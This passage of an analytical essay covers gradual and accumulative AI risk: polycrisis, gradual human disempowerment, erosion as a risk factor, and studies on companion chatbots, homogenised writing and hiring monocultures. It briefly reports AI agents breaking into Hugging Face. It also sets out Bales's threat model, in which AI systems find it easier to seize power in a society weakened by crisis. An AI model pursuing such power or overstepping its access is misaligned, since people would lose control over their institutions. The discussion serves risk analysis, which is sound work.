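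Ord's phrase "the point where we failed" still suggests an identifiable moment, and a gradual path may not have one. When a lorry brings down a rusty bridge, the lorry triggers the collapse, but the inspectors failed years earlier. Society might likewise pass the point of no return long before the trigger, on a day when nothing unusual seems to happen. Ord could accept this, since a decisive moment can go unnoticed, but people who watch only for dramatic events would probably miss such a moment.

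### Erosion as a risk factor

Background erosion could also count as what Ord calls a risk factor, like war between great powers. He took the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from causes such as cancer and heart disease but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. The size of a risk factor is the difference it makes:

Contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe) − P(catastrophe if the factor were removed)

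Accounting for the effect of erosion does not require a second kind of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century of a cyberattack like the one in MISTER and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that society is weak when it comes. On the earlier figures, such an attack has a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe in a weak society and a 1 per cent chance in a healthy one. The total risk is 10 per cent of the average of those two chances, or 1.05 per cent. If society were certain to stay healthy, the risk would be 0.1 per cent. Erosion therefore contributes 0.95 percentage points, about nine tenths of the risk from this pathway.

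Preventing the attack would remove the full 1.05 points. As with the tribunal's four services, the separate contributions add up to more than the total, because most of the danger requires both the attack and the erosion.

Erosion matters even more when it affects several pathways. Suppose there are five possible triggers, including the cyberattack, each with the same figures. The total risk is about 5 per cent. Preventing every cyberattack would reduce it to about 4.1 per cent, and so would reducing the chance of a weakened society from 50 per cent to 40. These numbers are invented, and protecting institutions could be far harder than stopping a particular attack. But the calculation shows that analysts can include erosion in a model based on separate pathways, and that the results can even justify making it a priority.

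This is a serious alternative to Kasirzadeh's approach. It covers the takeover of a divided world and the attack after years of erosion, and it lets an assessor include decline without deciding which type of catastrophe has occurred. It also puts her claim about social harms in a form that researchers could in principle test, by estimating how much less likely a catastrophe would be without a particular harm.

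The slow decline without a trigger still does not fit as a risk factor, because a risk factor makes some other catastrophe more likely, and here the decline is the catastrophe. An assessor would have to list it as a separate pathway, as Ord seems to do with the "slow slide". Risk factors are also easy to leave out. Ord has acknowledged that his estimates for particular risks do not include their effects as risk factors, such as the danger created by being on the brink of nuclear war even if the war never happens. If someone who developed the concept left those effects out, a company that assesses one model at a time is unlikely to include them unless its policy requires it.

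### What depends on the choice

There is a case for adding up developers' contributions to risk even if the accumulative hypothesis is false. Vredenburgh points out that each decision to build or deploy a slightly more advanced system may add a little to the probability of a decisive catastrophe. Someone who applies the precautionary principle (roughly, avoid policies that carry a significant chance of very serious harm) to one such decision will probably approve it, because the added risk is tiny and the benefits are large. They would probably favor caution if they applied it to all the decisions together. The principle does not specify whether to assess the decisions separately or together, so even people who expect only sudden catastrophes have to choose.

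If technical limits prevented anyone from building a superintelligence, the danger in Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis would disappear, but the accumulative danger could remain because it comes from the widespread use of many systems, none of which has to be superintelligent. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI for decisive risks, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors for accumulative ones.

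Erosion also affects developers' thresholds, whether one regards it as a second route to catastrophe or as a risk factor. OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds mainly by what a model can do. But a model becomes more dangerous if hospitals and governments become less able to respond to an attack, so a safeguard that is adequate today could be inadequate in ten years even if the model has not changed.

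The choice also affects how much warning to expect. Some philosophers hope that a serious but survivable AI accident would persuade the public to support a ban, much as accidents at nuclear power stations turned people against nuclear energy. Vredenburgh doubts that this would work for at least some accumulative risks, because a system can withstand shocks until it reaches a tipping point. Before the financial crisis, a bank that ran short of cash could borrow from another, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter regulation. If AI weakened society in the same way, there might be no early disaster large enough to persuade the public to support a ban.

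## Interacting harms and gradual loss of human influence

Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on a particular series of disasters. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) gives a more general reason to expect AI harms to worsen one another. Some of them could weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. A polycrisis is a group of crises that do more damage together than separately. Other researchers worry that people could gradually lose influence over their own institutions even while those institutions seem to be working well.

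### Three claims about polycrisis

Bales divides the argument into three claims:

1. HARMS: AI will cause several kinds of harm that it is natural and useful to consider separately.
2. INTERACTION: together, these will do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. CATASTROPHE: the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales asks if each claim is plausible enough to worry about, whether or not it is likely. He doesn't try to prove any of them. NASA engineers apply the same standard to possible failures when they plan a mission.

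HARMS is the easiest to support. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. One cyberattack, WannaCry, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. HARMS requires only that enough of these harms occur.

Interaction between harms is central to the argument. Bales looks for a single mechanism that could connect many of the harms. If a harm reduces society's response capacity, it will probably make other harms worse too, even ones that have nothing else in common with it. Another way to defend the argument would be to examine the harms in pairs. For example, hackers might steal the knowledge needed to make a weapon, or people who feel left behind by inequality might be readier to believe false rumours. But seven harms make 21 pairs, and each would need its own evidence.

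### Four ways to lose response capacity

AI could weaken the social contract by putting people out of work and widening inequality. Bales draws on historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to describe how inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it, with support from a wider public that feels shut out. The resulting unrest leaves the state less able to deal with other problems.

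Harms can also use up the existing capacity to respond. Officials dealing with a wave of cyberattacks can't spend those same hours on an epidemic. At the worst points of the COVID-19 pandemic, British hospitals had little room for other emergencies. Repeated disasters can also wear people down until they no longer make good use of the resources they have.

Elites may fail to act because money protects them. The closure of a public hospital matters less to someone who can afford a private one. If the most powerful people are the last to notice a problem and gain the least from solving it, the response will probably be late.

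Finally, AI could degrade the information people rely on. Disinformation can make them believe false things or distrust reliable sources, and rapid change makes it hard to stay informed. This would make it harder for a society to agree on what is going wrong, and therefore to fix it.

In the exhaustion route, demand rises while the country's total capacity stays the same, as in the earlier example of three simultaneous crises. Unrest, indifferent elites and bad information reduce the capacity itself, which can be worse. If a budget crisis cut the tribunal's output from 200 appeals a week to 140, its judges would fall behind on the usual 150 even without the four AI services.

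The routes can also feed back into one another. In Bales's example, disinformation disrupts society and costs people their jobs, unemployment alienates them, and alienation makes them more receptive to disinformation. How bad this gets depends on how much each round adds. Suppose each round does a fixed fraction r of the harm done by the round before. If r is less than 1, then:

Total harm = initial harm ÷ (1 − r)

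The loop doubles the initial harm when r is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. According to INTERACTION, the combined harm will be "much" greater than the sum, so its truth depends heavily on numbers like r, which nobody has measured for AI.

The evidence for the four routes is also uneven. The strain on hospitals during the pandemic is well documented, but Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

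### Three possible endings

Bales describes three ways in which a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe.

One possible ending is an extreme concentration of power. A few people, companies or countries receive most of the benefits of AI and use them to gain more power, while surveillance and autonomous weapons help them keep it. Weakened institutions can't stop them. If this lasted, humanity could lose most of its potential without going extinct. This seems to conflict with the rest of the argument, since a totalitarian state has plenty of state capacity. Bales suggests that capacity could fall in some countries and rise in others, or that a weak government could fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong state.

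Systemic loss of control can happen without a dictator. Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse lose out to competitors. The AI systems then serve the narrow interests of whoever runs them, or pursue easily measured targets, such as GDP, at the expense of what people want. By the time people object, they may have lost the skills and the ability to coordinate needed to take back control.

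The most familiar outcome is a takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. Bales thinks sceptics have less reason to doubt that AI will be capable enough to succeed, or power-hungry enough to try, if society is already in crisis. If a few powerful actors have put AI systems in charge of their affairs, those systems start with much of the power and need less skill to seize the rest. The attempt is also less risky, so even a system with a fairly weak drive for power might try. Bales mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America because power in those parts was concentrated and a single strike could capture much of it. A society in crisis would also be slower to recognise the danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

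This makes polycrisis a risk factor, in Ord's sense, for takeover. Bales points out that it is not an independent argument that AI systems will want power. Someone confident that they won't therefore has little reason to change their mind.

CATASTROPHE is also weaker than it may appear. As Bales defines it, the claim would be true even if one of the harms could have destroyed humanity's potential on its own. He considers a stronger version, in which the catastrophe would not have happened without the interactions, but chooses not to defend it.

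### Leaving out the benefits

Bales studies scenarios in which AI goes very badly wrong, and he expects the harmful effects to dominate in them. He therefore sets aside most of the good that AI could do, such as helping defenders more than hackers, exposing disinformation or making governments more effective. He also sets aside harms that offset one another. For instance, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and a visible crisis might make people warier of a takeover.

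This is a sensible way to look for possible failures, but it limits what the argument can establish. The probability of a catastrophe of this kind has two parts:

P(polycrisis catastrophe) = P(harms dominate) × P(catastrophe if harms dominate)

Bales's argument addresses the second part but leaves out the chance that the harms dominate. If the second part is 10 per cent, the overall risk is 5 per cent when the harms have a 50 per cent chance of dominating, but only 0.2 per cent when they have a 2 per cent chance. This omission especially affects INTERACTION, because if AI strengthens hospitals, courts and regulators more than its harms weaken them, society will be better able to handle each harm than before.

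Bales does not consider whether the benefits prevent the harms, though he says anyone evaluating the model would have to. This omission does not undermine his conclusion, because he claims only that polycrisis deserves further study, not that he has shown anyone should already be spending money to prevent it.

### Can people keep up?

The argument also rests on three assumptions about the coming decades. The first is that power remains divided among many people and institutions. The second is that AI agents become common, but none is like the paperclip-making superintelligence, which pursues its goal without limit. The third is that AI speeds up social change and people often adapt too slowly, but they can still follow what is happening and respond, at least with AI tools and more agile institutions. Bales contrasts this with a world that changes radically within weeks, days or hours. The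 assumptions describe only the starting conditions, so power can still become concentrated later.

Recent evidence makes the assumption about pace look doubtful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. At that rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, and more than thirtyfold in the year and a half between the New York legislature's first vote for the RAISE Act and the day the law takes effect.

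The pace has surprised specialists too. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. By early March the estimate was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of about 5 to 66 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3.

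The meaning of each doubling is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI progresses much more easily from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases. The trend also comes largely from software tasks whose answers a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

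Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress in real work is much slower than METR's chart suggests. At an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from a general index of AI capability, so the comparison is stronger evidence against such extrapolations than against METR's own measurements.

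Bales's assumption is about society, not test results, so a short doubling time does not refute it. A company may take years to reorganise its work around a model trained in a few months. But his scenario relies on legislatures and regulators keeping up, and their ordinary procedures can last several doublings.

They also need to know what is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which may be true. Even so, outsiders can read METR's main conclusions about how far AI is speeding up research at the company, but can't check much of the evidence.

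If change becomes too fast to follow, Bales's scenario will no longer describe the world, but people would have even less time to respond to each harm. Bales adds that a scenario that holds only briefly may still be worth preparing for, since a lot could depend on how people handle that period.

### Losing influence without obvious damage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines in much more detail how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Institutions serve human interests partly because people control them deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason, and one easier to overlook, is that economies, cultures and states can't function without people. A government that lets its population starve loses its workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do all their jobs, a government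 could neglect its people and still prosper.

| | Why it needs people now | What AI could change | What success might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending is about 70% | Income stops going mainly to workers, who then have less influence as consumers | Rapid growth |
| Culture | Ideas need human followers, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems create ideas and pass them on, even to one another | More art, and patient companions and tutors for everyone |
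| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate | AI provides the revenue, policing and administration | Less crime and better public services |

Humans could gradually lose influence without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defences may fear falling behind its rivals. Expectations add to the pressure. If students expect AI to replace accountants, fewer will train, and firms will then need AI to do the accounts.

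Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to existing states funded mainly by oil revenue. Governments that don't depend on their citizens' taxes tend to be less responsive to those citizens. The comparison supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. An optimist could conclude that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the revenue arrives.

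Gradual disempowerment differs from Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis because the steps need not do any damage. Suppose the tribunal replaces its judges with an AI system that decides every appeal fairly within an hour. The backlog disappears, claimants get their money, and an assessor who adds up the harms finds none. Then AI systems replace the staff of the benefits agency, the police and the officials who draft new laws, and do the work better. Ministers rely on AI systems to tell them what the law is and how to change it, and the officials who might have refused an unlawful order are gone. An assessor would notice this loss only by treating human influence as a valued component in its own right, alongside waiting times and crime rates.

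Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They consider even the relative kind an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own goals. It could also threaten people's welfare, because people without influence have no way to protect themselves if institutions later stop providing for them. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

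The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the least certain part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways it could happen but don't estimate how likely each is. A rich society could keep everyone comfortable by spending only a small part of its wealth, so they need to explain why nobody with power would choose to do so. They argue that competition would penalise anyone who did.

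### When one remedy weakens another

Institutions normally restrain one another. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these same connections can spread a loss of human influence from one institution to another. Tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to sway policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have a similar motive.

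A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. Suppose AI takes most people's jobs and the government supports them with taxes on AI profits. Nobody goes hungry, but the government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, and they now depend on its payments. Economic influence has shifted from citizens to the state. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read.

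Dependence on public money does not always make people powerless. Pensioners in many democracies rely on the state for much of their income but still have power as a group because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these governments still depend on younger workers and human officials, so the pensioners' case doesn't show what would happen if a state needed nobody. That is true, but it also means no historical case can test the most extreme version of their argument.

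### Feedback in the other direction

People who see this happening may try to stop it. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes risks worse but leaves out feedback that limits them. In his view, their scenarios still largely reflect technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

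His critique begins with how people interpret events, which a scenario will miss if it projects only the technology's direct effects. People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can change what happens. If customers wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them.

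People also organise. Jedlička recalls the Luddites, who broke power looms in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent opponents of AI have gone on strike in the film and television industry, held hunger strikes and tried to sabotage training data. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, in open conflict with people who have lost work or independence because of AI.

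Relationships with AI could strengthen both support for it and resistance to it. Someone who grows up with an AI companion may become attached to it and defend it, while someone who feels that AI systems are watching or directing them may rebel to recover their freedom.

The United States, the European Union and China also have different laws, welfare systems and ways of controlling companies. Early institutional choices can fix a technology's course for generations, as when Britain's Parliament settled a dispute between rival railway gauges in 1846. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, rather than cause the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

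His main proposal is to separate two kinds of singularity. A technological singularity is a hypothetical breakthrough, such as an AI system that rapidly improves itself. A social singularity is an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect the breakthrough, and that is powerful enough to redirect how AI develops or who governs it. Ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't qualify. Suppose voters become convinced that superintelligence is a year away and elect a government that closes the largest data centres. The social singularity would then come first, and the prediction of a technological one would have helped to prevent it. If the warnings failed, the breakthrough could still happen.

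The concept is a useful reminder that forecasts can change the future they describe. But it is hard to test, because nobody can say whether a movement is strong enough to count until it has changed the course of AI. Jedlička accepts that the timing and form of such a movement are difficult to predict.

### Would resistance work?

The critique is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask directly whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They think resistance could fail because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, governments could use AI to predict and break up protests, and countries that held back might lose ground to those that didn't. Jedlička mentions the point about policing but thinks Kulveit and colleagues give conflict too little attention.

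Much of the disagreement about whether people could resist gradual disempowerment is about timing. People have the most leverage while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers, and historical movements such as the Luddites had that advantage. The arguments that resistance will fail are most convincing after AI has replaced many of those workers and soldiers. A society that reacts early could avoid gradual disempowerment, but AI also seems most beneficial in the early stages, when people have the least reason to object.

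Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His argument therefore adds possible futures more than it rules any out. He considers a smooth decline less likely than the alternatives but gives no estimate.

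Conflict can also cause harm, so an assessor can't simply count resistance as a protection. In Bales's model, unrest is one of the ways a society loses the capacity to respond. A strike that wins better rules for using AI corrects the problem, but years of violence between AI's supporters and opponents could leave a country less able to handle a cyberattack or an epidemic.

Events in 2026 support the claim that society won't be passive. California began to apply SB 53, and New York prepared to apply its RAISE Act. Education Week reported in September that the country's two largest school districts had announced bans on student use of generative AI, in elementary and middle schools in New York City and for all students in Los Angeles. In November, according to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

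These responses are weaker evidence that society would correct a gradual loss of influence. The lawsuit followed a dramatic attack, and the single-incident rule in both state laws does not cover a slow decline. The school bans are the closest match, because they restrict an everyday use of AI that many students find helpful.

But a school district can require students to write their own essays without risking its survival. Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions to come under more pressure as their disadvantages grow, because people gain more by getting round them. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally fits that expectation. Jedlička's view would have much stronger support if a company or country kept a restriction that put it at a serious disadvantage.

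## Evidence that individually acceptable uses of AI add up to harm

Kasirzadeh, Bales, and Kulveit and colleagues all rely on the idea that AI's effects build up over time or across many users. Researchers have begun to test this. Most of the experiments follow individual chatbot users for a few weeks. Other studies compare the work of many people who use similar AI models, or follow job applicants as one company's software screens them for different employers.

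### The Trajectory Neglect Thesis

In an October 2026 position paper, Li and colleagues argue that safety assessments are prone to "trajectory neglect", in which assessors underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. A typical mistake would be to sample a chatbot's replies, find none unacceptable, and conclude that the chatbot is safe to confide in every day for a year. Testing longer conversations doesn't help if reviewers grade only the final answer.

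Li and colleagues' thesis is that there are gaps in the evidence. They don't rank gradual harms above existential threats. They also don't assume that heavy use is bad for people, and they cite a study in which people temporarily felt less lonely after using an AI companion. They argue that to call a change harmful, researchers must specify the bad outcome and examine how it relates to AI use.

Li and colleagues suggest mechanisms for others to test. For example, a flattering assistant might keep someone talking, gather increasingly personal details, and then use those details to steer the person's choices. Li and colleagues acknowledge that existing studies don't establish this whole sequence.

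### One user over several weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the experiments, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions, ranging in manner from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to either personal or political discussions. These participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation.

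At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session this lead had shrunk to 4 points, but people had become attached. Over the month, users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no significant effect on that inclination a month later. This is good evidence that repeated use can change people in ways that a test of one conversation would miss.

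It is less clear that the change was harmful. After four weeks, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (anxiety, depression and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that this was because talking about politics helped rather than because talking about personal matters hurt, but participants were not randomly assigned between those two studies. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They treat this as a sign of dependency, but without a decline in health it is at most a warning sign.

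Flattery may do more damage than warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 1,364 American adults into four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. The chatbot agreed with people in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged people in the third. The fourth group had no chatbot. People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which puts the average person with the agreeable chatbot at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group.

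They spent as much time with other people as before, and three of the experiment's four main outcomes showed no significant difference. Flattery did not change how well people felt others understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, or how highly they rated themselves. It did make them relatively more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice instead of friends and family, but this shift appeared early and then persisted. The satisfaction result comes from an exploratory measure, though the researchers registered it in advance. They also chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so ordinary conversations may have a smaller effect.

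Other trials have found no overall effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships, but the sample was too small to reliably detect an effect the size of the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so it could not compare using one with not using one.

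In the same trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. Heavy use may harm people, or people who are already struggling may use chatbots more. A survey that followed more than 2,000 adults for a year offers some support for both explanations. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) found that increased use of chatbots for company predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question. More chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection, but feeling disconnected did predict more chatbot use. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

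*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It reports that 33 per cent had an AI companion, and that those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The survey has the same problem of cause and effect, because it can't show whether the companions made anyone lonelier. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so AI companions have not replaced friends for most respondents.

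The experiments therefore give little reason to think that ten minutes a day with a chatbot makes the average adult lonely. They are much less informative about people who talk to one for hours. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of over 1,000 users of Character.AI, an app for creating virtual characters. The study found poor well-being among people who had few real friends and used such tools to make virtual ones. These may be the people most at risk, but they may also have been unhappy before they downloaded the app.

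### Better stories that resemble one another

Homogenisation is the loss of variety that occurs when many people rely on the same or similar AI systems. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers plot ideas from an AI model. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) recounts that readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but that the stories were also significantly more similar to one another. An assessor who read the stories one at a time would have noticed the improvement but not the similarity.

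Later studies have found the same pattern in other kinds of work. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found that ideas people produced with ChatGPT clustered more closely than ideas from human-only brainstorming. In three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev (2024), human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. Moon, Green and Kushlev compared people with an AI model working alone, so their results may exaggerate the effect of AI assistance. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most earlier work has this limitation.

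The loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by adding 300 plots from a model instructed to play ten different characters. Writers who used these plots produced stories as varied as those by people working without AI, and possibly more varied when each writer received only one plot. Much of the problem may therefore come from giving everyone ideas from a model with the same instructions. An AI company could vary the instructions in its own product without an agreement with its rivals, but it would first have to compare many users' work.

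How much harm the similarity does is also debatable. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which combines results from many experiments, found small but consistent gains when people worked with AI. Someone who reads three stories a year may be happy to have three better ones, even if they resemble thousands of others. Similarity could do more harm in science, where a hundred laboratories might pursue the same idea and neglect a better one. The experiments measured how similar the texts were but not what readers or scientists lost as a result.

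### Rejected by every employer

In hiring, the people who could be harmed are easier to identify. Many employers screen applicants with software from the same few companies, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. If the programs share a flaw, every employer using them could reject the same person, even though each employer made only one ordinary rejection.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Pymetrics normally builds a separate model for each employer, but it stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for other jobs. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications, and employers were very likely to reject those.

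Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation from pymetrics for any of them. If the decisions had been independent and each had the average rejection rate, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected every time, compared with about 0.02 per cent under the same assumptions. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates vary between jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rate, they still found more people rejected from every position they applied for than chance predicted, for every number of applications.

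However, rejections may not be independent even when employers share no software, because they may all reject the same unsuitable people. Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by analysing an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was very close to what would be expected by chance. They suggest that the excess of such rejections in their own data may therefore be specific to having one company assess everyone.

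The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers in the earlier experiment deliberately made their fictitious applicants equally appealing to each employer, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject. Real applicants differ in ability. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' quality, and without one we can't tell how much of the excess was unfair. A better test would put the same real applicants through several unrelated companies' software.

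They tested whether any applicant would be rejected by every model by simulating the results of 939 applicants applying to each of 495 models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. Applicants would have needed about 25 applications to reduce the chance of complete rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. This is a real burden but not a permanent exclusion from work, and it fell on relatively few people in the data because most had applied for only one pymetrics position.

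Even when employers use different companies' models, the same applicants may be rejected everywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated 20 firms that each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms' preferences had been unrelated. But all the firms were filling the same job, so some of the agreement may reflect applicants who were badly suited to it.

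*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Suppose five people apply to three firms that have one vacancy each. If the firms share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and the third hires the one after that. Three people get jobs and two don't, just as if each firm had used its own ranking. Shared software may change who is left out without changing how many. It could still be harmful, since a shared ranking could leave out the same two people again next month, while different rankings might get them hired. But the harm would then be repeated rejection of the same few people rather than higher unemployment.

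The pymetrics data also show that assessing only the total can hide racial disparities. American regulators may investigate when one racial group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, well within the guideline. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11 per cent of positions fell below the guideline for Black applicants, and these positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The combined figure hid these disparities because better results for some jobs offset worse results for others. Researchers therefore need to separate the jobs to find such disparities, as well as link the decisions about each person to find repeated rejections.

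### Does one harm make another worse?

No published study seems to measure an interaction between different kinds of AI harm, although one could be easy to overlook in such a large field. The closest work counts or ranks harms. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a database of real AI incidents to compare types of harm by severity and frequency together. Harms to the environment, infrastructure, property, physical safety and democracy ranked highest on its measure of concentration. This ranking could help a regulator set priorities, but it doesn't show whether, for example, a power failure makes disinformation more damaging.

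Adding up separate studies can't settle the question either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that harms can change in size when they affect one another, so an assessor can't assume that estimates from isolated scenarios still hold in combination. Even the effects of single harms are hard to trace. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of the measures that researchers use in AI ethics, found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component, such as a model or a dataset, to a harm that users later experienced.

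The simplest way to measure an interaction is to compare groups of people exposed to neither cause, only the first, only the second, and both. If the causes don't interact, their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes close to this design. They estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show the pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. The figure was also 23 for personal conversations compared with political ones, and it was 11 for both together. The combined effect is considerably stronger, as Kirk and colleagues say, but it is about what adding the two effects would produce. One extra case in 23 is about 4.3 per 100 people, so two such effects should produce about 8.7 per 100. One in 11 is 9.1 per 100, and rounding alone could explain the difference.

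This is only a rough check, because each figure of 23 is an average over people with and without the other cause. The result is consistent with the toxicologists' experience that causes often simply add up. But both causes were features of the same chatbot and contributed to one possible harm, so we can't infer from this result whether unemployment and disinformation would do the same.

### From small effects to catastrophe

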